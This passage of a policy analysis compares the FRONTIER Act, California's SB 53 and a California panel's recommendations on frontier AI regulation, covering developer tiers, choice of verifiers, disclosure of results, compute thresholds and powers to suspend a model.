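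The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. It uses the same compute threshold as California, 10^26 FLOP, and adds duties as developers get bigger. The amounts below cover the previous three years, and a developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
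|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed verifier assess whether its safety practices are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage but replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". A court could check this by looking at what people can already find, without deciding who counts as an expert. The bill also counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

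The three plans give different answers to four practical questions:

| | *Trust but Verify*, applied to SB 53 | California's November recommendations | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer, with government checks on its claims | Licensed independent auditors, to state standards | The developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest |
| Who pays? | The developer, for its own tests | The developer, possibly with the state choosing the auditor | The developer, which chooses its verifier |
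| Who sees the results? | The public sees the developer's disclosures, and the state receives incident reports | State agencies, at least for incidents | Commerce sees full reports, and the public sees redacted ones |
| Who may change the compute threshold? | The Legislature, after yearly advice | The Legislature, under current law | Commerce may raise it, but only Congress may lower it |

### Choosing and paying the verifier

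A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel therefore recommended in November that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. The developer could still pay, but it couldn't choose a lenient auditor. The panel also proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

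Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers choose their verifier. King expects competition to improve the verifiers' work, because a company won't want one that is slow or incompetent. This seems optimistic, since a company may also prefer one that finds few problems. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. That threat has to be the main deterrent, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

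The standard the verifier must apply is also vague. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Unlike SB 53, the bill makes probability part of the standard. But it sets no maximum level of risk, so it could allow a very profitable model to impose more risk than a less useful one. To apply the standard literally, a verifier would need something like the expected-harm calculation, whose result can change several hundredfold depending on the assumptions.

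Each verifier would propose its own tests and measures when it applies for a licence. This keeps outdated methods out of the law, but two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model because one allowed ten times as many tokens as the other. The bill has the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for assessments, so the department could prevent this by fixing the number of runs, the token budget and the treatment of cheating for all verifiers.

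### Who sees the results

At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't get an unfavourable finding softened before the government saw it. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports too.

These duties also cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Covering internal use matters most for automated AI research, where a model can have effects long before its release. California's panel would have developers also disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. If progress sped up, this could help show how much AI contributed.

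Verification could take about 18 months to begin, even if Commerce licensed the first available verifier on the day it finished the licensing rules. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules, and once it licensed that verifier, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. Companies might release several generations of models in that time.

### Who may move the threshold

The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The department would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in training efficiency. Those advances are usually a reason to lower a threshold, but Commerce couldn't do so, and model A would stay outside the law until Congress changed it. King wants Commerce to be able to move the threshold in either direction.

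King also criticises the bill for requiring both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory could spend well over $10 billion on research before it had anything to sell and still escape the verifier. If its revenue were below $50 million, it wouldn't count as a "large" developer either, so it wouldn't need to publish a safety framework. Requiring only one of the two conditions would fix this.

California's Legislature considered and rejected a more flexible arrangement. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers with a yearly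 report to the Legislature. The November recommendations would restore the audits.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with companies. CAISI could then extend the definition to cover model A without a new law. But companies would help decide which of their own models the definition covers, so CAISI should publish its reasons for each change.

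### Stopping a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk without asking a judge first, a step Anthropic's draft bill would require. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Before making a final finding, the Secretary would have to apply any test methods the department had published that are relevant to the danger. A published cyber range test could therefore inform a decision to suspend a model without automatically triggering a suspension.

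This power covers only frontier models, so the Secretary couldn't use it on model A even after an attack. It does cover model B, but the Secretary should never have grounds to use it there. Under the bill, B's developer might have to assess the risk again if it later released the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, a verifier can recommend corrections, but a developer wouldn't be fined for ignoring them. The fines in that part of the bill are for failures such as withholding access, missing a report or making false statements. Commerce could close this gap by requiring a developer to adopt the corrections or limit access to the model until it does.

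California's panel would let the state order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and would require companies to show in advance that they can shut their models down. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A regulator could also hear about a model like A from whistleblowers.

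The FRONTIER Act could prevent California from trying some of this, because it would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside verification or incident reporting duties on developers where these concern catastrophic risk. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the compute threshold for these duties would be much harder to lower, because a state could no longer add smaller models on its own.
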